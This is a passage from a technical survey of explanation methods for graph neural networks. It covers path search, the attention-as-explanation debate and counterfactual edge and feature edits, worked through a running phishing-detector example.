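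The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer network on a graph of 1,000 nodes, Xiong and colleagues estimate that computing the relevance of every walk would take more than 10^11 seconds. Dynamic programming would help, but it is hard to apply for two reasons. First, relevance can be negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of two candidates. Second, a representation is a list of numbers, so each step of a walk involves a table of proportions, with one entry for each pair of positions in the lists at the two ends of the step. The relevance of a walk is a sum over all these positions.

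The sum is the harder problem. Suppose a URL's representation has two positions, and relevance can reach the URL from the target through domain A or domain B. Through A, the two positions receive 8 and 0. Through B, they receive 0 and 3. A looks better at this point, with a total of 8. But if four nodes each supplied a quarter of the first position, and a single node supplied all of the second, then the best walk through A has a relevance of 2 and the best walk through B has 3. A program that kept only the route through A would discard the best walk. This can't happen with attention weights, because each step is a single number.

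Xiong and colleagues accept some risk of this error. Their approximate search, AMP-ave, sums over the positions at each node and keeps the route with the largest total. This choice is right if the next step back divides relevance in much the same way whichever position the relevance comes from. They found that this similarity was high on average on four datasets, but they do not guarantee that the search is accurate.

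Another test of AMP-ave used a simulated epidemic. In each of 100 scenarios, 2% of 1,000 people start infected, and over four time steps each carrier infects their neighbours with a probability of 0.6. A four-layer network learns to predict who will be infected at the end. The simulation records who infected whom, which provides a true chain of infection to compare with AMP-ave's walks. The five walks that AMP-ave ranked highest included the true chain 94.22% of the time, and finding the top walk took 0.137 seconds.

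This experiment also comes close to testing whether important paths can be built from individual edges. Xiong and colleagues compared AMP-ave with two simpler methods that scored each edge separately, then assembled walks from the highest-scoring edges. Both simpler methods recovered clearly fewer of the true chains than AMP-ave. This suggests that assembling walks from separate edge scores is a poor strategy, but the scores came from gradients, so the experiment didn't measure how well attention would do.

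### An exact search and a wrong turn

He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, point out that AMP-ave is a version of a textbook algorithm. If each node has one copy per layer, edges lead only from one layer to the next, so the graph has no cycles and a single pass through the layers finds the highest-scoring path. They use this to propose a search that they claim finds the most relevant walk exactly. It scores a walk by multiplying the gradients along it, which measure how each representation responds to the one before, and then multiplying the result by the features of the walk's starting node.

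The running time is proportional to

L × (number of nodes + number of edges) × the cost of one matrix multiplication

because the program visits each node and edge once per layer and multiplies matrices at each visit. The original analysis of AMP-ave had the square of the number of nodes in place of the sum. He and colleagues show that the tighter bound holds for the basic version of AMP-ave too. Their own test graph has 1,000 nodes and about 4,000 edges, so the sum is about 5,000 and the square is a million.

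They tested their search on another infection task, in which a four-layer network predicts how many steps a person is from the nearest infected person. The network was right about every node in the test graph. Among nodes with only one shortest path from an infected person, their search recovered 99.07% of these paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%, with no significant difference in running time.

In one case where AMP-ave failed, the infected node was three steps from the target. The new search found all three steps. AMP-ave took what He and colleagues call a "wrong turn" at layer 3, where its approximation favoured the wrong node, and the rest of its path continued from there. Greedy tracing can go wrong in the same way because it considers only the next edge, whereas AMP-ave compares whole routes but misjudges one of them.

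The new search may not be exact. He and colleagues explain that AMP-ave averages over the positions at each node, while their algorithm keeps them all and combines them at the end. But as written, the algorithm still keeps only one route from each node to the target, and it selects that route before the earlier node in the walk is determined. The example with domains A and B would mislead it too. Xiong and colleagues likewise conclude that the search for the best walk between nodes can't be split into separate choices at each layer. The 99.07% shows that the search works very well on this task, but it measures agreement with the true infection paths and doesn't show whether the search always finds the walk with the highest score.

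The claim also covers only networks without skip connections, which carry a representation past one or more layers. With a skip connection, a walk does not always take exactly one step per layer. This restriction excludes the detector in *EvoMail*, whose classifier receives the email's representations from all layers. One could add edges from every layer's copy of the email to the classifier and search the larger graph, but the new edges would have no attention weights to guide a search by attention, because the classifier does not use attention to combine the layers.

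Most importantly, these walks provide no evidence about attention, because the network that He and colleagues tested sums the messages from each node's neighbours and has no attention weights. Unlike a product of attention weights, gradients account for the learned matrices and for how the network transforms each sum. The high recovery rate is therefore evidence for searching over whole walks with gradient scores. An exact search over attention weights would find the path with the largest product, but that path might not be the most important one.

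### Paths that have to support the prediction

Some explainers change the graph and observe how the prediction changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network, or need it only to compute gradients. *PaGE-Link* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to networks that predict missing links, such as which paper an author might like. The explanation is a set of short paths between the two ends of the predicted link.

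PaGE-Link first removes nodes with few connections, which are unlikely to lie on a useful path. It then learns an edge mask by adjusting the numbers until two conditions hold as well as possible. The network should still predict the link when each edge counts only as much as its mask value says, and edges with high values should form good paths. A path's score is

sum over its edges of ( log of the mask value − log of the degree of the node the edge leads to )

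where the degree is the node's number of edges. Maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising a product, so this is again a search for the largest product. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can do it if the length of each edge is minus its score. During training, the program keeps finding the five best paths, raising the mask values on them and lowering the rest.

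The degree term penalises paths through generic nodes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of recommending vanilla ice cream to someone who bought a vanilla cookie. Both products belong to "grocery", but so do many others, so "vanilla" is a better explanation. A mask value of 0.9 on an edge to a node with 100 edges contributes a factor of 0.009, while a value of 0.3 on an edge to a node with two edges contributes 0.15. The penalty makes paths more informative to a reader, but it doesn't come from the network, which may well have relied on the generic node.

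One experiment favours PaGE-Link because the true explanations were short paths without high-degree nodes, which PaGE-Link prefers by design. Zhang and colleagues had used these paths to decide which links to add to a citation graph. PaGE-Link's mask separated the edges on these paths from the others better than two adapted explainers did, scoring 0.928 against 0.829 and 0.586, where 0.5 is chance.

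Students, engineers, researchers and professors, some with no background in graph neural networks, also compared explanations from the three methods for 100 predicted links. They saw the explanations without the methods' names and chose the best account of why the model predicted the link. Of 340 responses, 78.79% chose PaGE-Link. The competing methods often returned scattered edges that didn't connect the author to the paper, so the preference for a connected path isn't surprising. In the first section's terms, this is strong evidence of plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness, because the respondents couldn't know what the network had computed.

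PaGE-Link also checks only that the masked graph as a whole supports the prediction. It never tests a path by itself, so a path can score well because its edges matter for other reasons.

### Blocking one path at a time

xPath, introduced in *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023), does test individual paths. It was designed for heterogeneous graphs, where two paths between the same nodes can mean different things. Suppose a network classifies an author's field as AI, and an explainer identifies a second author as the reason. The two authors may share a co-author, or they may have published at the same conference. An xPath explanation therefore consists of a cause (the second author) and one path from it to the target (the first author).

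Deleting a node or an edge can also block other paths that use it. In the phishing example, deleting the edge from D to E would block the host (H) as well as the URL (U). To block only the path from U through D to E, xPath makes a copy of D with the same features, removes the edge from U to D, and connects U to the copy instead. The copy passes messages to D's other neighbours but not to E. H can still reach E through D, and U can still reach everything else. Li and colleagues prove that this procedure blocks every walk that follows the path, including those that go back and forth along it, and preserves an equivalent of every other walk to the target.

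The network then makes its prediction again on the altered graph, and the path's influence score is

( +1 if the predicted label changes, −1 if it doesn't ) + the drop in the probability of the original label

If blocking a path lowers the probability of phishing from 0.9 to 0.6 and the label stays the same, the score is −0.7. If the probability falls to 0.4 and the label changes, the score is 1.5. Paths that change the label when blocked rank above those that don't. A score below −1 means that blocking the path raised the network's confidence in its prediction, so xPath treats the path as invalid.

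Testing every path would take too many runs of the network, so xPath also searches greedily, but less narrowly than attention tracing. It starts at the target and keeps a fixed number of candidate paths. In each round, it extends the longest of them by one step in several randomly chosen directions, tests the new paths, and keeps the best of the old and new ones. If it kept only one candidate in the phishing example, it could make the same mistake as greedy tracing. Blocking the one-edge path from S to E also blocks everything that reaches E through S, so the first round again compares totals. Room for a second candidate could let it keep both S and D after that round and go on to find U. Keeping more candidates makes such mistakes less likely but requires more runs.

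Li and colleagues report that xPath's explanations are more faithful than those of other explainers they adapted to heterogeneous graphs. In networks with attention, however, the proof guarantees only that the other walks still exist, not that they keep their weights. In the phishing example, D's inputs are U, with a weight of 0.9, and H, with a weight of 0.1. When xPath removes the edge from U to D, H is the only input left in the softmax at D, so its weight becomes 1. D's value then jumps from 1.9 to 10, and the email's score rises from 1.295 to 4.94. Although the path through U had added 0.405 to the score, blocking it makes the network more confident that the email is phishing, so xPath would discard the path with the largest attention weight as invalid.

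## Does a high attention weight mean that the edge mattered?

A path weight is the share of a node's starting value that reaches the target, but the node's effect on the score also depends on the value itself. The network in the phishing example only takes weighted sums, so multiplying each path weight by the value at the start of the path divides the email's score of 1.295 exactly:

| Path | Path weight | Starting value | Contribution |
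|---|---|---|---|
| E, D, H | 0.045 | 10 | 0.45 |
| E, D, U | 0.405 | 1 | 0.405 |
| E, S, M2 | 0.165 | 2 | 0.33 |
| E, S, M3 | 0.165 | 2 | 0.33 |
| E, S, M1 | 0.22 | −1 | −0.22 |

Ranked by contribution to the score, the greedy path (E, S, M1) comes last. M1 lowers the score, so using this path as the explanation treats evidence against phishing as the reason for the flag. The path with the largest weight, which ends at the URL (U), comes second. The host (H) contributes the most, through an edge with a weight of 0.1, the smallest in the graph.

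Greedy tracing goes wrong at the first step because it follows the sender (S), which has the higher attention weight but adds only 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 to the score. The domain (D) adds 0.45 × 1.9 = 0.855, about two thirds of the total.

In this simple network, we can fix this by searching for the path with the largest contribution. The exact search from the previous section does this if it starts with each node's value instead of 1. The best candidate at S is then 0.6, from M2 or M3, and the best at D is 1.0, from H. Since 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.45 is larger than 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33, the search returns the path E, D, H. It still works when some values are negative, as long as none of the weights are.

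However, contributions depend on which value counts as zero. Suppose every starting value and the phishing threshold rise by 1. The weights at each node sum to 1, so the score also rises by 1 and the network makes the same decisions. But U now contributes 0.405 × 2 = 0.81 and H contributes 0.045 × 11 = 0.495, so U ranks first. The original ranking is right only if 0 is a neutral value, neither suspicious nor reassuring. In a trained network, someone has to choose the neutral value, for example the average over all emails.

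Nonlinear functions can also leave no obvious way to divide a node's output among its incoming messages. Suppose a node receives weighted messages of 2 and −3, and the network replaces negative totals with 0. The total is −1, so the output is 0. Removing the −3 raises the output to 2, but removing the 2 changes nothing. Relevance propagation and gradients handle this with different rules, which can give different results.

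### Routes around attention

The contributions above still assume that everything reaches the email through an attention weight. In *EvoMail*, much of the information doesn't. Apart from a constant and some random dropout during training, its update is

m(k, v) = sum over the selected neighbours u of v of alpha(k, u to v) × ( W_neigh h(k−1, u) + W_edge r(u, v) )

h(k, v) = LayerNorm( σ( W_self h(k−1, v) + m(k, v) ) ) + h(k−1, v)

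Here r(u, v) is a learned list of numbers for the type of relation, and LayerNorm rescales a list to a standard average and spread. The last term is a residual connection, which adds the node's previous representation to the new one.

Only m(k, v) contains attention weights. The email's previous representation enters the update twice, once through the matrix W_self and once through the residual connection. Its original features therefore reach its layer-1 representation by two routes and its layer-2 representation by four. The classifier uses both representations, so six routes from the features to the classifier contain no attention weights. With three layers, there are 14 such routes.

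The same holds for every other node on a path. After the trace moves from E to S, it can only stop or continue to one of S's neighbours. But S's representation at layer 1 also contains S's own features, which arrived through W_self and the residual connection. If those features caused the flag, a path that continues to an earlier email points to the wrong source.

*EvoMail* doesn't measure how much information takes these routes, and its accuracy results give conflicting evidence. BERT, a language model that classified the emails from their text alone, had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases) of 86.9, compared with 89.6 for the full detector. An email's own content is therefore enough for most correct classifications. But removing the language model from the attention mechanism reduced the detector's F1 score to 75.4, a surprisingly large loss if the detector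 relied mostly on the email's own features. This suggests that attention matters for accuracy overall, but it doesn't show which route mattered for a particular email.

The model selects K neighbours before it applies attention, and this step can also leave out evidence. The selection score rises with a neighbour's number of connections. A newly created phishing domain would probably have few connections, so it could be left out even though an analyst would want to see it. Its absence from the path would therefore not indicate how suspicious it was.

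For the neighbours that remain, the attention coefficient is

c(k, u to v) = language-model score + β × structural score + γ × similarity of h(k−1, u) and h(k−1, v)

*EvoMail* computes the language-model score by encoding a description of the two nodes, their relation and the task, and passing the encoding through a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. This score and the structural score are the same at every layer. Only the similarity changes, and since it lies between −1 and 1, an edge's coefficient can differ by at most 2γ between layers. If γ is small, the weights are nearly the same at every layer, and a path mostly reflects how the language model scored the descriptions, which would itself need explaining.

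GAT avoids one of these problems because its softmax includes the self-loop, so a trace can stay at the same node when the self-loop has the largest weight. Residual connections and a classifier that uses the output of all layers require another method, such as gradients, which account for every route.

### The same ranking at every node

Brody, Alon and Yahav prove in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that when two emails have the same neighbours, GAT can't rank those neighbours differently for each email, even though each coefficient depends on both ends of an edge.

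The proof is short. Splitting the learned list a in GAT's coefficient into two halves, a1 and a2, gives

c(u to v) = LeakyReLU( a1 · W h(v) + a2 · W h(u) ) = LeakyReLU( r(v) + s(u) )

The term r(v) is the same for all neighbours of v. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the highest s(u) gets the largest weight. Since s(u) doesn't depend on v, every node ranks its neighbours by the same scores. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

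The receiving node can affect only how evenly the weights are spread. In this example, emails A and B have the same three neighbours, r(A) is 0, r(B) is −3, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2:

| Neighbour | s(u) | Weight at A | Weight at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Sender | 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Earlier email | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

At B, all three sums are negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks the differences between them to a fifth of their size, which brings the weights closer together without changing their order.

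A greedy trace through a GAT therefore always moves to the neighbour that ranks highest in an order fixed for the whole layer. Even if the network flags A as phishing and passes B as legitimate, both traces start with the URL. Any trace that reaches a neighbour of the top-ranked node at that layer goes to that node next, so one domain could appear in the evidence paths of thousands of emails. The weights are still the shares that the network used, but the path reveals little about how this email differs from others with the same neighbours.

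Brody and colleagues built a simple task to show what static attention can't do. Each node in one group has a letter and a number, and each node in a second group has only a letter. For each node in the second group, the model must predict the number of the node with the matching letter, so each needs to attend to a different neighbour. A GAT with one head couldn't learn even the training examples. In a version with ten nodes in each group, all ten nodes in the second group attended mostly to the same neighbour.

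Their remedy, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

GAT: c(u to v) = LeakyReLU( a · [ W h(v), W h(u) ] )

GATv2: c(u to v) = a · LeakyReLU( W [ h(v), h(u) ] )

GATv2 applies the nonlinear function after the matrix W and before the list a, so the coefficient no longer depends on a simple sum of one term for each node. Suppose each representation is a single number, W computes the two differences h(v) − h(u) and h(u) − h(v), and both entries of a are −1. LeakyReLU leaves the positive difference unchanged and multiplies the negative one by 0.2, so the coefficient is −0.8 times the distance between h(v) and h(u). Each node then attends most to the neighbour whose value is closest to its own. A node with value 1 gives more weight to a neighbour with value 1 than to one with value 5, and a node with value 5 does the opposite. GATv2 solved the matching task perfectly with one head, even with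 100 nodes in each group.

Static attention is less of a problem when some nodes are important to all their neighbours. Veličković has agreed that this may have been true of the citation datasets he designed GAT for in 2017. GATv2's greater flexibility doesn't make its weights better explanations. Shin and colleagues found that attention-based edge scores tracked changes in the output much less closely in GATv2 than in GAT, and they attribute this to the predictability of static attention.

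*EvoMail* uses neither formula. Its language-model score and similarity term depend on both nodes together, so its emails can rank the same neighbours differently.

### Combining several heads

A GAT layer with several attention heads concatenates their outputs, and each head has its own static ranking. Brody and colleagues found that eight heads were enough for GAT to fit the training examples of the matching task, but it still did poorly on new ones.

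The usual way to get one weight per edge is to average over the heads. Suppose the first head gives the sender 0.9 and the domain 0.1, and the second gives the sender 0.3 and the domain 0.7. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the trace moves to the sender. But the next layer multiplies the heads' outputs by learned numbers. If it multiplies the first head's output by 1 and the second's by 3, the sender's total is 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 and the domain's is 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.2, so the domain has the larger share. Taking the maximum over heads would also pick the sender, and tracing each head separately would return one path through the sender and one through the domain.

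The choice also affects longer paths. With four heads and three layers, there are 4³ = 64 ways to pick one head per layer. Averaging the heads' weights at each layer and multiplying the averages gives the same number as averaging the path's weight over all 64 combinations. Averaging is reasonable if every head draws equally on every head in the layer below. If one head uses the output of only one head below it, most of the combinations describe routes the network barely uses.

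Shin and colleagues averaged the heads before applying GATT. They then measured how closely the scores matched the drop in the network's confidence when they changed an edge's attention coefficient to 0. In two-layer networks, the correlation changed little between one head and eight. In three-layer networks it fell on all three citation datasets:

| Dataset | One head | Eight heads |
|---|---|---|
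| Cora | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Citeseer | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Pubmed | 0.85 | 0.60 |

They suggest that the larger networks had learned to ignore some of their heads, which an average would still count. Another of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. In a three-layer network with four heads, they kept one head per layer and tried different combinations. The correlation hardly varied, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0003, and they concluded that the heads had probably learned similar weights. If so, averaging should lose very little. This experiment used four heads rather than eight, so both findings could be right, but together they don't clearly explain why the scores got worse.

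For a particular network, one could simply trace every head and check whether the paths agree. If they don't, an average hides the disagreement.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention could also fail as an explanation for a more general reason, which researchers first debated for text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if very different weights would have led to the same output, the actual weights can't be the reason for it. For each input to a trained model, they searched for attention weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the output within a small margin, and for many inputs they found very different weights. They also found that attention often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, as *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) notes in a summary of the debate.

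The phishing example allows the same kind of change. S receives −1, 2 and 2 from M1, M2 and M3, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives a weighted sum of 0.8. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 would give the same sum, so the email's score would stay at 1.295. But the greedy path would end at M2, which raises the score, instead of M1, which lowers it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace computed the alternative weights separately for each input. A model computes its weights with the same parameters for every input, so it can't set them independently for each one. In the phishing example, M2 and M3 have the same representation, so GAT and GATv2 would compute the same coefficient for both at S, and no choice of parameters could give one 0.6 and the other 0.

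Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed a stricter test, which trains a whole second model to make the same predictions with different attention. Training minimises

difference between the two models' predictions − λ × difference between their attention weights

where λ sets how much the second part counts. If training succeeds, a single set of parameters can produce the alternative weights for all inputs. Its success seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) obtained clearly different weights for text classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be tied more closely to the output in those tasks, or the training method may just have failed there.

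A successful second model proves only that another network could reach the same predictions with different attention. The first network still used its own attention weights. Two analysts can likewise reach the same verdict for different reasons, and each can describe their own reasons correctly. Jain and Wallace's argument is stronger against the claim that attention gives *the* explanation of an output than against the claim that it gives one of several.

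Wiegreffe and Pinter also suggest simpler checks, such as replacing the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention, and there is little reason to interpret the weights. On the Amazon data, a version of the product recommender KGAT with equal weights had almost the same recall as the one with learned weights.

Graphs leave less room than texts for alternative attention weights in one respect, because many nodes in real graphs have few neighbours, while a text often has hundreds of words. An email with one neighbour always gives it a weight of 1, so there are no alternatives. With two neighbours and one layer, usually only one pair of weights gives a particular score.

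With more layers, there are more ways to change the attention weights while keeping almost the same score. In the phishing example, suppose the weights at E change from 0.55 for the sender and 0.45 for the domain to 0.4 and 0.6, and those at D change from 0.9 for the URL and 0.1 for the host to 0.93 and 0.07. The score is then 1.298, almost the same as before, but the greedy path changes from E, S, M1 to E, D, U. These changes are fairly small, and unlike the alternative weights at S, they don't require the network to treat identical nodes differently. An evidence path can be much less stable than the weights it comes from, because greedy tracing keeps only the largest weight at each step.

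Training can make alternative attention weights harder to find. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that moving attention away from its original pattern changed predictions more in text models that also learned to predict masked words than in ordinary ones. For graph networks, *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) found that attention gave more faithful explanations when training rewarded the model for concentrating attention on few neighbours. Both methods must be applied during training, so they can't help an analyst who wants to understand an existing detector.

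### Contributions that add up by design

A more radical remedy is to build a network whose output is a sum of separate contributions, so that nobody has to estimate them afterwards. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, did this for a system that answers questions with the help of a knowledge graph. The system retrieves a part of the graph that is relevant to the question, and a graph neural network encodes it for a language model. They replaced this encoder with one that computes

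h(i) = sum over all nodes j of f( features of j ) × ρ( 1 / (1 + distance from j to i) ) / (number of nodes at that distance from i)

The function f can be as complicated as necessary, but it takes only one node's features as input at a time. The learned function ρ controls how influence changes with distance. The encoder sums h(i) over all nodes i, then applies a final function. The importance of node j is the part of this sum that contains f(features of j).

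This avoids several of the problems above, because the importance includes the node's own value as well as a weight, there are no heads to combine, and no nonlinear function mixes the nodes before the sum. But the formula uses only distances, so it doesn't produce evidence paths. In the phishing example, M1 and H are both two steps from E, so they would have the same factor in h(E) regardless of which nodes lie in between.

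The simpler design also limits what the encoder can learn, since two nodes can't modify each other's effect. Kor Sade and colleagues tested it on biomedical questions and measured how often the system's first answer was correct:

| Encoder | Nodes retrieved within one step | Nodes retrieved within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| GAT | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| GCN | 0.291 | 0.291 |
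| GIN | 0.292 | 0.341 |

GCN and GIN are common graph neural networks without attention. The additive encoder does about as well as the others on the smaller graphs, but much worse than GIN on the larger ones. Kor Sade and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the small differences may just reflect that variation.

They then gave the language model only the 25 nodes with the highest importance. The share of correct first answers fell from 0.285 to 0.257 on the smaller graphs and from 0.293 to 0.212 on the larger ones, the latter a drop of about 28%. To find out why, they examined a question about which tablets or capsules act on the gene MAPK1. Three genes or proteins accounted for about 60% of the total importance. Many of the other nodes, such as drug classes, accounted for almost none of it, but they connected the important nodes to one another. They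 conclude that removing these nodes also removed connections the language model needed.

This is plausible, but the experiment removed every node outside the top 25, not just the bridges. The answers to the MAPK1 question are medications, while the three most important nodes are genes or proteins. If some correct answers ranked below 25th, the experiment removed them too. Removing only the bridges, or an equal number of other low-scoring nodes, would distinguish between the two explanations.

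A node can contribute little itself and still be necessary. The domain in the phishing example has no starting value, so its own contribution is zero, but 0.855 of the email's score passes through it. A list of exact node contributions would leave the domain out, but an evidence path could include it.

The importance scores are also exact only up to the encoder's output. Another network transforms that output before the language model receives it, and the language model also receives the retrieved graph as text. The scores don't cover this text, which bypasses the encoder much as some information bypasses attention in *EvoMail*.

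*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a related model for hypergraphs, in which one edge can join more than two nodes, and tests its learned weights by removing neighbours. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random one. The ratio fell to 3.0 when the top ten were removed, because those ten already accounted for most of the possible effect. The result was weaker on a second dataset, and random removal is an easy baseline to beat. Still, the test shows that a large weight can identify an influential neighbour in a network designed for that purpose.

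## How do counterfactual methods explain a prediction by a minimal change?

Removing a neighbour and running the network again measures that neighbour's effect directly, whatever its attention weight. Counterfactual methods use this kind of test to search for the smallest change to the graph that changes the prediction, and they give that change as the explanation. For example, if the email had not contained a link to this domain, the detector would have let it through.

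De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, write the search as a constrained minimisation. If f is the trained network and G is the original graph, then

G* = the graph G' with the smallest distance(G, G') such that f(G') ≠ f(G)

The explanation is the difference between G and G*. The distance may count only deleted edges, or it may also include added edges and altered features. The network stays fixed. The definition doesn't use attention weights, so it also applies to networks without attention.

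### Every single deletion in the phishing example

The phishing example has only seven edges, so we can try deleting each one. The email (E) has a score of 1.295, which must fall to 0.9 or below for the email to count as legitimate. After each deletion, the weights of the node's remaining neighbours are scaled up to sum to 1 again, as they were when xPath cut the URL (U) off from the domain (D) and left only the host (H). The calculation holds the attention coefficients fixed. The last column shows the scores if a program removes the message but doesn't rescale the other weights.

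| Deleted edge | Score with rescaling | Score without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| D to E | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| H to D | 0.89 | 0.845 |
| M2 to S, or M3 to S | 1.012 | 0.965 |
| S to E | 1.9 | 0.855 |
| M1 to S | 1.955 | 1.515 |
| U to D | 4.94 | 0.89 |

With rescaling, deleting either the email's link to the domain or the domain's link to its host changes the label, so there are two equally small counterfactual explanations. The second deletion only barely changes the label, and with a threshold of 0.85 only the first would change it.

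The greedy path runs from E to the sender (S) and then to an earlier email (M1). Deleting either edge on this path raises the score. An analyst who read the path as the reason for the flag would be wrong, because these two edges lowered the score more than any others except the URL's.

A short formula explains the pattern. If a node's inputs have a weighted average of h, and one neighbour has value x and weight α, then deleting that neighbour changes the average by

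α / (1 − α) × (h − x)

Deleting a neighbour therefore lowers the score only if the neighbour's value is above the average. The attention weight affects the size of the change but not its direction. S has a value of 0.8, which is below E's average of 1.295, so deleting it adds 0.55 / 0.45 × 0.495 = 0.605.

Rescaling also avoids having to choose a neutral value, because the same two deletions still change the label if every starting value and the threshold rise by 1. Without rescaling, a missing neighbour counts as a neighbour with value 0. Four deletions then change the label, including one on the greedy path, and raising all the values and the threshold by 1 would increase that number to six. Yao and Zhao (2026) chose not to rescale in their *RACE* experiments, so their results measure the effect of losing a message rather than the network's output on a graph that never had the edge.

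### Learning which edges to delete

Seven edges have 128 possible subsets, but 100 edges have about 10^30, so most methods search with gradients. Lucic and colleagues introduced the approach that later work builds on, CF-GNNExplainer, in 2021. As De Sanctis and colleagues describe it, the program learns an edge mask in a loop:

1. It gives every edge an adjustable number and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function.
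2. It keeps the edges whose values are at least 0.5 and deletes the others.
3. It runs the network on the remaining graph. If the label has changed and no earlier solution was closer to the original graph, it stores this one.
4. It computes a loss, adjusts the numbers to reduce it, and returns to step 1 until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The loss replaces the strict condition that the label must change with a sum of two terms:

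loss = prediction term + β × distance term

While the predicted label stays the same, the prediction term is the negative of the network's error on that label, so lowering the loss increases the error and moves the prediction away from the original label. Once the label changes, the prediction term becomes 0. Only the distance term remains, and minimizing it restores deleted edges.

Because of the threshold in step 2, a small change to a mask value usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. De Sanctis and colleagues use a standard workaround that ignores the threshold when computing gradients.

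In the phishing example, suppose each mask value multiplies its edge's attention weight before rescaling. At the start, shrinking the mask on the edge from H to D lowers the score fastest, at a rate of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for the edge from D to E and 0.20 for each of the edges from M2 and M3 to S. Gradient descent therefore shrinks these four masks at once and initially favours the edge from H to D, although deleting the edge from D to E would lower the score further. If β is too small, several mask values may drop below 0.5 together. If β is too large, the penalty can stop the program from deleting anything. The procedure does not guarantee that the solution it stores is the smallest one.

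### Decision regions shared by many graphs

CF-GNNExplainer solves a separate optimization problem for every prediction. Bajaj, Chu and colleagues object in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) that such a solution can fit the noise in one graph, so that a trivial change to the graph produces a different explanation. Their method, RCExplainer, instead uses decision boundaries that many graphs share.

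It applies to networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Such a network turns a graph into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a classifier assigns a class to the embedding. The classifier divides the space of embeddings into regions with flat sides, and all graphs in one region get the same class. Each side satisfies an equation of the form

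w · x + b = 0

where x is a point in the space. To find a boundary, RCExplainer takes the embedding of a training graph and measures the gap between the two highest class scores. The gradient of this gap gives w, and b is the gap minus w · x. A network can have exponentially many boundaries, so the program samples some of them. It then picks boundaries greedily to form a region that contains many graphs of one class and few of any other. After removing the graphs it has covered, it looks for another region, and continues until it has covered them all.

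The next step trains a second, small network, which takes the representations of an edge's two endpoints and outputs the probability M that the edge belongs in the explanation. During training, the program makes two copies of each graph. In one copy each edge has weight M, and in the other it has weight 1 − M. The loss is

λ × same-side term + (1 − λ) × opposite-side term + β × size + μ × indecision

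The same-side term is small if the first copy and the original graph are on the same side of every boundary of the region. The opposite-side term is small if the second copy has crossed at least one boundary. The last two terms favour few edges and values of M close to 0 or 1. RCExplainer therefore optimises for explanations that are both sufficient and necessary, whereas CF-GNNExplainer optimises only for necessity.

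However, crossing a boundary doesn't always change the label, because several regions can belong to the same class. Bajaj and colleagues measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the explanation, and RCExplainer did best at every explanation size on three datasets. Yao and Zhao later counted changed labels instead and found the opposite order. On ACM, a network of academic papers, an objective adapted from RCExplainer changed 14.8% of predictions, and one adapted from CF-GNNExplainer changed 21.6%. Because they adapted both methods to a new kind of graph, their results are stronger evidence about the objectives than about the original programs.

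Once trained, RCExplainer took 0.01 seconds per graph on a dataset of molecules, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. To test stability, Bajaj and colleagues added random noise to graphs without changing their predictions and checked whether the eight most important edges stayed the same. RCExplainer was the most stable method, and a version without decision regions was clearly less stable on two of the three datasets. Stability is useful to an analyst who sees many similar emails, but it doesn't establish faithfulness, since a program that always gave the sender as the explanation would be very stable even if the sender had no effect on the prediction.

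### Adding edges and changing features

Deleting edges alone can't change some predictions. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 5 and the applicant has more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting edges would only take her further from approval, but adding one connection would get her approved.

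CF-GNNExplainer can't find this answer because it multiplies each mask value by the original entry for that edge, which is 0 if the edge doesn't exist. The product and its gradient are then 0 for any mask value. XPlore, the method of De Sanctis and colleagues, stores the graph in the mask itself and lets the program adjust the value for every pair of nodes. It also multiplies each feature by an adjustable number. The table shows how often each kind of search changed the label on four of their datasets.

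| Dataset | Deletions only (CF-GNNExplainer) | Deletions and additions | Also feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial trees and cycles | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

The first row makes sense because deleting an edge can break a cycle but can't create one. On PROTEINS and AIDS, nearly all the improvement came from changing features rather than adding edges.

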